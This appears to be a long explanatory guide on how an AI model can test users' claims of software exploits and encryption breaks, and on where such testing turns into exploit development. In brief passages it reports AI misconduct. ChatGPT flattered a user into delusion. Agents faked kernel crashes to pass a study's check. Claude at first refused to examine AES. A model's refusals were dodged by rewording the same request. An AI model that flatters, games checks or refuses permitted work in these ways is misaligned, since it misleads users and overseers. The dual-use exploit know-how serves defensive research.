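| Assumed test | True claims that pass (of 50) | False claims that pass (of 950) | Probability of a real flaw after a pass | Probability of a real flaw after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good environment, no control run | 45 | 380 | 11% | 0.9% |
| Good environment, control run | 45 | 19 | 70% | 0.5% |
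| Poor environment, control run | 25 | 19 | 57% | 2.6% |

With a control run, the flaw is about five times as likely to be real after a failed test in the poor environment as after one in the good environment. The probability left after the failure in the poor environment is small because the calculation started at only 5%, and the failed test removed just under half of that.

Published studies suggest the assumed rates are plausible. The assumed 40% is slightly below the share of false reports whose tests still ran on patched contracts, and the assumed 2% is slightly above the share that passed a before-and-after comparison of values. But about one in six false scanner findings passed the same comparison. At that rate, with 90% detection, a successful test would mean about a 22% chance that the exploit is real, so a tester can't assume that every control reduces false successes to 2%.

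A test may also detect a real flaw less than half the time. Dang and colleagues could reproduce only 28% of real flaws directly from published reports. At that rate, a failed attempt by the assistant would lower the probability that the claimed flaw is real from 5% to 3.7%. After filling the gaps in the reports, they reproduced 78.7%, and at that rate a failed attempt would lower the probability to 1.1%. Both detection rates come from people testing known flaws, so an assistant's rate could be higher or lower.

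The starting probability that the claim is true also matters. If it is 15%, about the share of reports that curl confirmed in early 2026, a success in a test with a 2% false-success rate would raise it to about 89%. The starting probability would be much higher for a student's exploit of a flaw that already has a CVE, so a failed run would more likely be due to a problem with the test than to the absence of the flaw.

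Repeating the test doesn't always add evidence. If the libcurl build lacks the protocol that the exploit needs, every run will fail for that reason, so ten failures provide no more evidence than one. The user would learn much more from running the test with a corrected build.

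## Testing a claimed break of encryption

An AI assistant can test some claims without a copy of anyone's software. Suppose another user claims to have found a fast way to factor RSA keys and pastes a Python script for doing so.

RSA is an encryption and signature system from 1977. To make a key, a program multiplies two large, randomly chosen prime numbers. The product goes into the public key, which anyone may have. Whoever knows the two primes can work out the private key, which decrypts messages and signs documents. Multiplying 53 by 61 gives 3,233 in one step, but someone who has only 3,233 must search for the two primes. In a modern key the product is at least 2,048 binary digits (bits) long, or about 617 decimal digits, and no publicly known method can factor a number that large in practice. A fast factoring method would let anyone work out a private key from its public key.

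### Keeping the secret from the attack

As with the random strings in exploit tests, a program outside the sandbox can create the secret and check the answer. Here it picks two random primes of equal length and passes only the public key into the sandbox. The script succeeds if it returns the two primes.

A script that can't read the generator's files can still reproduce the secret if the generator starts from a fixed seed, a value that determines all its "random" choices. Published challenge numbers are also unsuitable once someone has solved them. Stamm-Wilbrandt, who times factoring programs, notes that the factors of the challenge numbers from RSA-100 to RSA-250 are publicly listed, so a model may reproduce them from its training data.

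A successful test is much more likely to come from leaked primes than from a real break. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the user's method can factor full-size keys, and a one in a thousand chance that the test leaks the primes. After one success, the chance that the method is real is only about 0.1%. A second success, with a key made by a different program on a different machine, raises that chance to about 50% if the two setups leak independently. Factoring an unsolved challenge number would be even better evidence, because nobody involved in the test knows the factors.

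Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, provided such evidence in September 2026. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, he posted 130 digits on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number that nobody had publicly factored, and anyone could confirm Lu's claim with one division.

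But a correct factor doesn't show how someone found it. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu ran the number field sieve, the standard method for large numbers, on graphics processors, rather than using the "good old paper and pencil" the magazine had asked about. The job took about 4,900 processor-days and cost roughly $414,000. AI coding agents helped speed up the software, which used existing mathematics.

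The user's script may call a standard factoring library, and the user may not know this if a model wrote the script. The script would then return correct factors even if the new method doesn't work. The assistant can search the code for such calls before running it.

The test keys should be ordinary ones. *FactHacks* (Bernstein, Heninger and Lange, 2012) lists several methods that work only on weak keys. If the user's script succeeds on keys the user made but fails on the tester's, the flaw is probably in the user's key generator. That could still matter if other people use the same generator.

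### Why a small success proves little

The user's demonstration probably factors small numbers. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. For a number below 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, the square root is below 2^20, or about 1.05 million. There are only about 82,000 primes in that range, and a computer can try each of them in turn, a method called trial division, in a fraction of a second.

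Published experiments on quantum computers often use numbers of this size. *Factoring six-digit integers with superconducting quantum circuits* (2026) describes a circuit that scans candidate pairs of factors. Trial division can factor a six-digit number by testing at most 168 primes. In *Analyzing the Performance of Variational Quantum Factoring on a Superconducting Quantum Processor* (2020), Karamlou, Simon, Katabarwa and their colleagues factored 1,099,551,473,989 with three qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

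The 13-digit number 1,099,551,473,989 is unusually easy to factor because its factors, 1,048,589 and 1,048,601, are only 12 apart. Fermat's method, which is centuries old, finds them on its first try. It rounds the number's square root up to 1,048,595, squares that, and subtracts the original number. This leaves 36, which is 6 squared, so the factors are 1,048,595 minus 6 and 1,048,595 plus 6. Karamlou and colleagues were studying how noise and circuit design affect the processor, and an easy number is fine for that. But their result is almost no evidence that the processor could break RSA keys, whose primes are random and far apart.

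### Measuring time against size

A fair test runs the claimed break and a standard program on the same machine, using the same set of larger and larger keys. The table gives Stamm-Wilbrandt's times for one such program, msieve, on a desktop processor. The last column gives times for a hypothetical method that also takes one second at 59 digits, but whose time grows with the cube of the number's length.

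| Length of number | msieve, measured | Invented method, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 59 digits | 1 second | 1 second |
| 79 digits | 70 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 100 digits | 1.5 hours | 4.9 seconds |
| 110 digits | 13.7 hours | 6.5 seconds |
| 617 digits (2,048 bits) | not feasible | 19 minutes |

The two methods can't be told apart by speed at 59 digits, but the difference is enormous by 100 digits. If the running time really grew as slowly as the user claims, the method would break a full-size key within hours. The assistant can therefore test the claim on larger numbers instead of arguing about small examples.

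Before each run, the assistant should ask the user to predict the time for the next size, and write the prediction down. Suppose the script takes 0.02 seconds to factor a 12-digit number, 0.2 seconds for 14 digits and 2 seconds for 16. The user expects a breakthrough and predicts 3 seconds for 18 digits, but the run takes 20. The time is growing tenfold with every two digits, as it does with trial division, even if the write-up calls the method something else. At that rate, a 59-digit number would take around 200 trillion years.

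Factoring times vary by chance, so the assistant should time several fresh keys of each size. It should also plot the times on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line that is easy to extend to larger keys.

Coding agents may not run experiments or collect timings unless the instructions call for it. Lawrence, who built a factoring program with OpenAI's Codex, found that it wrote code well but tended not to do either, and it once abandoned a small factoring task partway through.

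Some methods are faster only on large numbers, so being slower than msieve at 59 digits doesn't refute a new one. The slope is better evidence, but it can also mislead if someone extends it far past the sizes they tested. This test supports the conclusion that the method has no advantage up to 100 digits, but not that RSA is safe from the idea.

### Testing the step that everything depends on

Some claims come without a program that could factor a large key. In 2021 the cryptographer Claus Schnorr claimed that a version of his method could factor numbers of up to 2,048 bits. In *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, Ducas (2021) traced the approach to a 1991 paper by Schnorr.

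Readers soon pointed out that, by Schnorr's figures, setting a new factoring record should be practical, and they suggested trying RSA-260, an unsolved 862-bit challenge number. Nobody factored it for another five years, until Lu did so with the standard method.

A missing record is only indirect evidence, though. Ducas wrote a public test of the claim itself in the mathematics program Sage. Like the standard methods, Schnorr's collects many "relations", which are matches between products of small primes, and combines them to get the factors. It looks for them in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, where a point close enough to a chosen target may yield a relation. The claimed speed depended on getting enough relations from a fairly small lattice. Ducas found in experiments that this didn't happen, and that the lattice would have to be much larger than Schnorr had claimed.

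Ducas could therefore test the claim without factoring a large key or finding the faulty line in a difficult paper. An assistant can do the same when a claimed attack is too large to run, by identifying which intermediate result the speed estimate relies on and measuring how often that result appears.

In December 2022, Yan and colleagues revived the idea, proposing that a quantum computer could find closer lattice points and so factor large numbers with few qubits. They factored numbers of up to 48 bits with 10 qubits and estimated that 372 qubits might be enough to challenge a 2,048-bit key. Trial division also factors 48-bit numbers easily, so the significance of the result depended on the estimate.

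Testing the estimate didn't require a quantum computer. *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"* (2023) concluded that the method would fail even if the quantum step were perfect. The fault lay in the non-quantum part that Yan and colleagues had taken from Schnorr, and the findings matched those of Ducas. *Quantum and Classical Combinatorial Optimizations Applied to Lattice-Based Factorization* (2023), which tested both quantum and non-quantum versions, reported some promise in the approach but concluded that 1,000-bit numbers were still out of reach.

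When part of an attack needs equipment the tester doesn't have, the tester can replace that part with a perfect stand-in. If the attack still fails, better equipment won't make it work. If it succeeds, the claim is still unproven, because the real equipment may never perform that well.

### SIKE and Chen's lattice algorithm

SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the fourth round of a selection process at NIST, the US standards agency, when Castryck and Decru posted an attack with working code in July 2022. Doge Protocol (2022), a forum user, relayed their timings in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. On one processor core, the attack broke two challenge keys in about 4 and 6 minutes, and SIKEp434, a size proposed for real use, in about 62 minutes.

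Running the code confirmed the break within days. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, Sutherland (2022) told his audience that this was "not a theoretical attack" and planned to run it live. He reported times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger sizes. The highest security level took only about 20 times as long to break as the lowest, when it should have been astronomically harder.

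Oudompheng and Pope (2022) then rebuilt the attack in different software, as described in *A Note on Reimplementing the Castryck-Decru Attack and Lessons Learned for SageMath*. This makes it very unlikely that a trick in the original program explained the result. By the final version of their paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2022) had cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes. Anyone could have confirmed the break within an hour by running the attack, even though SIKE's reputation suggested it would fail.

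Two years later, Yilei Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, described a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem behind much post-quantum encryption. Running code couldn't help test this claim, because no existing quantum computer could run the algorithm. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, called the result "an extremely big deal" if correct, although it wouldn't quite have broken the main systems. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised suspicion of such algorithms until someone could code and test them.

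Chen posted the paper on 10 April. On 18 April he announced that two readers, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, had independently found a bug in step 9 that he didn't know how to fix. The step relied on a repeating pattern that the preceding state didn't have, so he withdrew the main claim.

One broken step was enough to refute the claim, but confirming a long proof means checking every step. Reported errors need checking too. On 16 April 2024, Shmueli also reported an error in Chen's paper, in *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, but withdrew the note three days later. An assistant that thinks it has found a mistake should name the exact step and, if possible, work a small example that shows it failing.

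### How people checked the AI results of 2026

AI systems now produce real attacks on encryption, and checking them can take longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model found. Each of the two main results cost roughly $100,000 in model use.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme under review at NIST. It reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version, HAWK-256, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, few enough to run. HAWK-256 exists only as a target for researchers, and the sizes meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026). Those remain impractical to attack. Breaking a small version is stronger evidence of a better attack here than in factoring, because the previous best attack was far slower at the same size and there is a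 mathematical explanation of how the gain carries over to larger keys. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

Another attack recovers keys for LEA, a cipher for small devices, when it is weakened from 24 rounds of scrambling to 13. Anthropic's researchers could pick a random key, run the attack and see within hours whether it recovered that key. This is the same test as for RSA, with a key in place of the two primes.

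The second main result was an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can run it because it needs about 2^105 chosen messages. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was right. Neither was a cryptography expert, so specialists might have been quicker, but an ordinary user's assistant won't have specialists either.

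Claude at first declined to try, insisting that AES was too well studied for there to be anything to find. That belief is usually sensible, but it was wrong this time. An assistant should likewise be careful not to dismiss a user's claim just because the cipher is famous.

Google DeepMind's agents improved an attack on RSA signatures that use 1,024-bit keys, a size no longer considered safe. Antipov reported that the team checked the improved attack in a sandbox by reproducing a benchmark that people had already solved. The estimated improvement was 1,600-fold, but the test run used 3.5 times less processor time. The two figures may well measure different things, which is a good reason to report an estimated speedup separately from a measured one.

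Rumors also spread in late November that an Anthropic model had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Metz explains in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that the actual result was a theoretical quantum attack on some post-quantum mathematics. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the attack's main claims had also been translated into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Such a check can catch an error like the one in Chen's step 9, but it doesn't show whether the attack matters in practice.

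To learn whether the new attack threatened real encryption, people had to estimate how many operations it would need at the sizes used in practice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards. As one dimension of the problem increases, the number of operations grows more slowly for the new attack than for older ones. But the standards hold that dimension at 256 and become stronger in another way. A user could therefore be right that their method "scales better" and still be no closer to breaking real encryption.

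### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, asked ChatGPT a question about mathematics. He spent around 300 hours in the conversation over the next three weeks, and he and the chatbot developed a theory they named "chronoarithmics". Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that ChatGPT had said the theory could break encryption. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) reported that he contacted cybersecurity agencies and that his health, work and family life suffered. He is suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

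Brooks tried to check the ideas by asking the chatbot more than 50 times whether they were sound. Futurism quotes one exchange in which he asked whether he sounded crazy, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy". Fifty answers from the same model in the same conversation are little better as evidence than one. A statement from ChatGPT that it had run a simulation would not have helped either, unless Brooks could read the code and see the output from a tool that had actually run it.

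A real test would have started with asking ChatGPT to write a program that takes a public key and returns its two primes. If ChatGPT couldn't write one, there was no attack to test. Otherwise, trying the program on a new 59-digit number would probably have been enough, since standard software on a desktop computer can factor a number that size in a second. The program would most likely have failed or turned out to be an ordinary factoring method under a new name. Either result would have given Brooks evidence beyond the chatbot's opinion, possibly on the first day.

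A second opinion from Google's Gemini ended the delusion. That opinion was correct, but another model might have agreed with the first model. An assistant that receives a claim like this can be kind and still insist on the number.

### Whose keys and messages to use

The test should never use another person's key, password file or intercepted message. If a user offers a bank's public key as a more convincing target and the attack works, the sandbox will contain the bank's private key. A fresh key of the same size tests the method equally well without putting anyone at risk.

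The same holds for other secrets. If the user claims to recover passwords from their scrambled form, the assistant can invent passwords, scramble them with the same software and settings, and keep the originals outside the sandbox. If the user claims to read encrypted messages, the assistant can write and encrypt its own messages for the test. If the user says a certain router makes weak keys, the assistant can run the router's key generator locally rather than collect keys from other people's routers.

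Some attacks need more than a public key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes one from 2026. The attacker gets a system to apply its private key to billions of chosen numbers, then uses the answers to work out the result for a new number without factoring the key. For a 2,048-bit key this reduces the work from about 2^112 steps to 2^90, which is still impractical. Testing such a claim on a live service would mean sending it billions of requests.

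The assistant can write a small local program that holds a short private key and answers requests from the user's script without revealing the key. After the script's last request, the assistant gives the script a new random number. The attack succeeds if the script returns the result that the private key would have produced for that number, which the script had no chance to request earlier.

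## When checking an attack becomes building one

A fair test of the libcurl script may require some repairs, but repeated debugging can turn a failed script into a working attack. At some point the assistant moves from testing to exploit development, which means writing or repairing an exploit until it works or works reliably.

The table lists the kinds of help an assistant can give, roughly in order of how much they could help an attacker.

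| Step | What the assistant does in the libcurl case | What it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the code by reading it | Describes what the server sends and which part of libcurl the user blames | Suggesting a reply that would work better |
| Run it unchanged | Runs it in the sandbox against the test program, with a memory checker and a control run | Running it against anyone else's program or server |
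| Repair the environment | Installs the right release, build options and supporting libraries | Weakening default protections and presenting the result as a normal installation |
| Fix faults unrelated to the attack | Corrects a wrong folder path or changes a port that another program is using | Handing back a repaired script that does more than show the bad write |
| Repair the attack's own logic | Reports that libcurl rejected the reply, and asks what the user meant to send | Working out a reply that would get through |
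| Make it reliable, fit it to other versions or aim it at real systems | Runs the same reply against other releases to see which ones have the flaw | Turning the bad write into a takeover, adapting the reply to each release or adding real addresses |

A correct exploit can fail because of the test environment, so repairing the environment can decide the result. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) had a language model write exploits for known flaws and build the systems to test them on. Their exploit for Sudo, a tool that gives Linux users administrator rights, was correct but failed at first because Debian had already added the fix to a package that still looked like an older version. They then compiled a vulnerable release from the original source and tested the exploit on that.

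They couldn't do the same for CVE-2024-6874, a flaw in libcurl itself. It appears only when libcurl uses Apple's own library to convert international domain names, which they couldn't build in their containers. The CVE's summary didn't mention this requirement. Their code called the right function, and the flaw was real, but they couldn't confirm it. An assistant in that position should report the claim as untested rather than start changing the attack to find something that works on the system it has.

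To decide whether a fault is unrelated to the attack, the assistant can ask whether it would also stop an ordinary web server. A wrong folder path is unrelated because it would stop an ordinary server too. Correcting a wrong length inside the malformed reply means working on the attack, because that fault wouldn't stop an ordinary server.

Describing an edit that would make the exploit work counts as repairing it, just as editing the code does. For example, "This would work if the length were eight bytes longer" is a repair, even if the user only asked for an explanation.

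### Who supplies the missing step

One way to decide where to stop is to ask whether a change supplies the step the user claimed to have. The libcurl user claims to have a reply that makes libcurl write past the end of its memory. If the assistant corrects a folder path, the reply is still the user's and the run still tests their claim. If the assistant designs a new reply that causes a bad write, it has found a flaw, but possibly a different one. The run no longer tests the user's claim, and the assistant has begun developing an exploit.

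This criterion is based on reasoning, and no experiment supports it. It uses one question to decide both what a run can prove and how much the assistant's help would benefit an attacker. The two answers usually agree because the step the user claims to have is normally the hard part.

The assistant should compare the change with the written claim as well as the script. If the write-up gives a length of 65,536 and the script sends 65,563, the user has swapped two digits, and correcting them adds nothing that wasn't already in the write-up.

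A case from Lotfi and colleagues shows why the wording of the claim matters. According to the official description of a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, a Full HD screen recording of at least 346 frames can trigger the flaw. Their exploit failed with 346 frames, but they reproduced the flaw using the file from a published proof of concept, which had 519. A tester who stopped at 346 would have wrongly refuted the claim. Trying 519 changes the attack's input but still tests the claim, because 519 is "at least 346".

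### Where the criterion fails

Suppose the user has found a real missing check in libcurl, but the script has a plus sign where it needs a minus sign, and nothing in the write-up shows what that line should calculate. By the criterion, the assistant should stop, which leaves a real flaw unconfirmed because of one character. It can ask the user what the line is for. A user who understands the flaw may spot the mistake, but one whose script came from another model probably won't.

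The size of the change is no guide here. One character can be a typing error, or it can be the whole discovery.

The criterion is also too strict about old flaws. Suppose a student's script attacks a CVE from years ago, and working exploits for it are widely available online. Repairing the script is still exploit development, but it gives an attacker little that a search wouldn't. Refusing may even put the student at risk, since they may look for a working copy on GitHub, where attackers plant fake ones. The assistant should still check what is public, because the published code may only crash the program, and an exploit that takes control of it would then be new.

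The criterion can also be too lenient. A user might supply a complete attack that fails only because it looks for a file in the wrong folder. Correcting the path meets the criterion but produces a working attack. So the assistant must also check what the script does once it succeeds. If the libcurl script goes on to install a remote-access program, the assistant can remove that part, because the test needs only the bad write. It can also keep the repaired copy in the sandbox and give the user only the result.

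An assistant that compares each version only with the previous one may approve twenty small fixes that each look harmless but together amount to a new exploit. It can avoid this by comparing the latest version with the user's original.

### Feedback as help

An assistant can help someone build an exploit without editing a line of it. The user submits a script, reads why it failed, changes it and submits it again. A memory checker's report helps with this because it may show which function made the bad write and how far past the end of the memory block it went.

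Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that 20 versions all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the user has about an 88% chance of getting a working exploit within 20 rounds.

Real rounds aren't independent, because no number of attempts can exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Suppose half of such users are wrong about the flaw and the other half have a 20% chance in each round. The average chance in the first round is still 10%, but after 20 rounds only about 49% of the users have a working exploit. Feedback, on the other hand, can raise the chance of success in later rounds, since a user who learns from each failure should improve.

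*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in a study of 100 known, exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. An AI agent was given the patch for each flaw and asked to crash the unpatched kernel. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 flaws in the first run. Only six of those successes came from the first version of the PoC. The agent usually needed to see a version fail and revise it, and a success took 4.9 versions on average.

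Starting over helped much less. A second run reproduced 52 flaws, bringing the total reproduced at least once to 63. If the runs had been independent and every flaw equally difficult, the total would have been about 79. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one, and further attempts added none.

In this study, success meant causing a crash rather than taking over the system. The researchers rejected four cases in which agents had used a debugger to interfere with the kernel and fake a crash. On average, each success took about 12 minutes and cost about $2.49.

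Lotfi and colleagues also relied on repeated attempts. Their pipeline returned compiler errors, debugger output and failed test results to the model, which changed the exploit or its environment and tried again. It reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs, although a person had to help with some of them after the pipeline ran out of attempts. The number of rounds ranged from one to ten or more. A 2025 flaw in curl took four rounds. Its setup was much like the one for the user's claim, with a vulnerable program in one container and a web server in another.

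Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes tests that went beyond crashes. The internet infrastructure company ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. The model wrote code to trigger a suspected flaw, compiled it and ran it. If the run failed, the model revised its explanation and tried again. It could also combine several minor flaws into one working exploit. Other leading models found many of the same flaws but tended to stop after describing them. Cloudflare's account shows that Mythos Preview can build working exploits, but it gives no success rates.

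*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this success depends on feedback by withholding the results of running the code from a group of cooperating AI agents. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, the success rate fell from 59.1% to 17.5%. With feedback, the gains leveled off after about 13 rounds for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 17 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Without analysis of the running program, its agent produced about 25% fewer PoCs with one DeepSeek model and 42% fewer with another.

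### Verdicts and diagnoses

These experiments compare feedback with no feedback, or with feedback that contains less analysis. An assistant has a narrower choice between a verdict, such as "this reply didn't cause a bad write", and a diagnosis that explains why.

The closest measurements come from ordinary code repair. *FeedbackEval* (2025) gave five models one attempt to fix each of 572 faulty Python programs, with different kinds of feedback.

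| Feedback the model received | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| A bare verdict: the code is incorrect, please fix it | 53.1% |
| Output from failed tests | 57.9% |
| Diagnosis by a model that could see the correct code | 62.9% |
| Diagnosis by a model that couldn't | 48.8% |

Withholding the details made little difference. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two of the models. Test output again did only slightly better than a bare verdict, by 60.4% to 57.5% for GPT-4o and 66.6% to 62.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller experiment in Java showed no significant difference.

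Details may matter more over several rounds. On the *FeedbackEval* tasks drawn from real GitHub issues, test output outperformed a bare verdict by an average of 5.6 percentage points after one round and 7.4 after three. Details may also matter more for exploits than for ordinary bugs, because a model can often find a bug by rereading the faulty code, while an exploit may fail because of something inside the target that the script doesn't show.

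But more technical detail doesn't always help more. When Pu and colleagues took away the agent's debugger, its success rate fell by only one percentage point. When they removed the written explanations that came with the patches, it fell from 56% to 39%. They also examined 13 flaws that the agent never reproduced, and found that it had misunderstood the cause of eight. So an assistant that withholds memory addresses but explains exactly what triggers the flaw may be withholding the less useful information.

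The assistant can choose between a verdict and a diagnosis by considering whether the diagnosis would help the user fix the exploit. If libcurl checks the length and rejects every reply of the kind the user describes, the assistant should point to the check and explain it fully. The explanation shows the user why the claim is false, and the source code is public anyway. If the assistant can see that a slightly different reply would get past the check, a verdict is enough, because explaining how would amount to repairing the attack.

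A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. In *FeedbackEval*, advice from a model that couldn't see the correct code did worse than a bare verdict. An assistant that is only guessing why the exploit failed should say so or leave the guess out.

Even if the assistant gives only verdicts, the user can still make a long series of attempts, since the 88% calculation requires only that the user learn whether each version worked. The assistant can limit this by asking what has changed in the claim before running a new version. If the user has no new explanation and is just trying values, the assistant is no longer testing a claim. This limit helps less with software such as libcurl, which the user can install and test alone, than with a target that only the assistant can set up.

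Withholding a diagnosis also puts a strain on honesty. The assistant doesn't have to say everything it knows, but it shouldn't leave the user with a false belief about the result. It shouldn't call the claim false when only the script was faulty, pretend not to know why the script failed, or quietly make a bad repair. A fair reply might be:

> The script failed before it tested the flaw, so this run doesn't show whether libcurl has it. I think I know why it failed, but fixing the script would mean developing the attack, so I won't do that.

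If the assistant has good reason to think the flaw is real, it should say that too. An attacker would learn from this that more work may produce a working exploit. But if the assistant stays silent, an honest user may stop investigating a real flaw, and libcurl's maintainers may never hear of it.

### The case for fuller help

Maintainers need proof to decide what to fix first. Cloudflare found that models asked to look for bugs return many more tentative findings than solid ones, and each tentative one takes time to dismiss. A working proof of concept shows that the flaw is real, which is the first thing a reviewer will ask about.

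Some bug bounty programs now require a working proof of concept (PoC), including GitHub's, which covers flaws in GitHub itself, not in the projects it hosts. GitHub tells researchers, "Show us the boundary that can be crossed, not just that one theoretically exists." It considers a report incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without demonstrating it. GitHub also wants written steps that reproduce the problem, so a recording alone isn't enough.

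GitHub (2026) announced in July that researchers without an established record on HackerOne can make at most four submissions at first. A newcomer with a real flaw and a nearly working PoC could waste one of the four on an incomplete report because an assistant wouldn't fix the last error. They could also lose a reward, which is $10,000 for a critical flaw in the public program.

Confirming a flaw may not show how serious it is. OpenAI's pipeline produced exploits for only some of the Linux kernel bugs it reproduced, and a maintainer who saw only the crashes couldn't have told which. Minor flaws can also become serious when combined. Cloudflare notes that Mythos Preview could join minor flaws that would traditionally sit in a backlog into a single, more severe exploit. If those flaws had been reported only as separate crashes, they might have stayed in the backlog.

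Refusals may also stop the wrong people, since a capable attacker can run an automated pipeline for a few dollars per flaw. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's refusals were inconsistent. In one case, the model confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit, yet it gave a different answer to the same request in a different form. A model like this is more likely to turn away people who accept the first refusal than people who keep asking.

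These are strong arguments, and they would justify full help if an exploit were the only usable proof. In the libcurl case, though, a bad write is already enough for the maintainers to start on a fix, and an exploit would mainly help them judge urgency. An attacker could use the same exploit against many different programs until their owners updated. For an unpatched flaw in such a widely used library, the argument for stopping at the bad write is stronger.

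The case against repairing an exploit is weaker if the user wrote the target software, or if the flaw is old and almost everyone has patched it. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws stay unfixed for lack of an exploit, or how many attacks depend on repairs by a chat assistant. Good figures on either could strengthen or weaken the case. Whether the assistant should make the repair may also depend on who the user is and what the assistant's developer permits.

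### Proof without a working exploit

The simplest substitute is a crash report. In the libcurl case, it would contain the memory checker's output, the exact release and build options, and the reply that caused the bad write. Lotfi and colleagues needed such a report for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Their exploit was correct, but their automatic tests couldn't confirm it because the program's normal output showed nothing unusual. A memory checker reported that wolfSSL had read past the end of a memory block.

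A crash report includes the input that triggers the flaw, so it is still a small proof of concept (PoC). But if the user's own reply caused the crash, the assistant has added only the evidence. The assistant can't supply such a report if the script has never produced the effect.

A regression test can help there. Developers write these tests to make sure a fixed bug doesn't return, so the test fails while the flaw is present and passes once it is gone. For libcurl, the test could call the blamed function directly with a length that is too large. This would settle the case of the wrong plus sign, because the assistant could confirm the missing check without repairing the malicious server. The test can't attack anyone over a network, though the assistant should tell the user that the demonstration is its own. The test has to call the real function, not a copy that the model wrote, as Gezgin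 and colleagues found with PoC-Gym.

Such a test doesn't show whether a server could ever get that length to the function, because an earlier part of libcurl may reject it. Cloudflare checks this separately, because it found that models reason better when finding a fault and deciding whether an attacker can reach it are separate tasks. An assistant can make this second check by tracing the length through the source code from the network connection to the function. An attacker could learn from the trace where to look, but a finished reply would be more useful to them, and the maintainers need the trace to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability.

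If the assistant added the missing length check as a control, the user can also send that change to the maintainers as a patch, along with the test results from before and after the change. The maintainers should still review the patch, since Cloudflare saw a few model-written patches fix the original bug and quietly break something else. Running the project's existing tests on the patched version would catch some of these mistakes.

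A patch can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw is. The agent in the Linux study reproduced more than half of the flaws when it started from patches, and it still reproduced 39% without the written explanations. The user should therefore send the patch and the explanation to the maintainers privately rather than post them publicly while everyone is still running the vulnerable version.

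These substitutes suit open-source libraries best. A user can't write a patch for a website whose code they can't see, and GitHub's program wouldn't accept a theory about one. But a working PoC doesn't have to succeed every time or collect anyone else's data. If the program's rules allow it, one demonstration between two accounts the user owns may be enough.

A chain of minor flaws is harder to prove this way. The assistant can write a regression test for each flaw and explain how the flaws might combine, but an explanation is weaker evidence than a demonstration. If the maintainers think the combination could be serious, they can ask for a demonstration or build one themselves, and prepare the fix at the same time.

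## What AI developers allow and how claimed authorization is weighed

The assistant's developer may block a request to test the libcurl claim even if the assistant would accept it. AI developers publish rules for users, train their models to decline some requests, and run classifiers, which are automatic filters that can block a request or an answer.

A user often can't tell whether a classifier or the model itself stopped them. OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals in which the model responds but declines to help. An assistant can't switch off a classifier, and it shouldn't help a user reword a request to get past one. If it knows that a classifier stopped the test, it can say so and point the user to the developer's program for approved security work.

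### Anthropic's policy and classifiers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans people from using its products to find or exploit vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization. The ban doesn't cover lawful research on systems that the user owns, operates or has the owner's authorization to test. The policy also exempts work within the scope of a bug bounty program or a company's published disclosure policy. The libcurl test falls under the first exception because the tester operates both the test program and the copy of libcurl inside it.

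The classifiers can be stricter than the policy, and Anthropic says a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke a rule. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. Two of them are "dual use", meaning they cover help that is useful to both defenders and attackers. The last column of the table is an inference from the examples Anthropic gives, since Anthropic's list doesn't mention a case like this one.

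| Category | Some of Anthropic's examples | Intended treatment | In the libcurl case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, taking malware apart to study it | Allow | Adding the missing length check |
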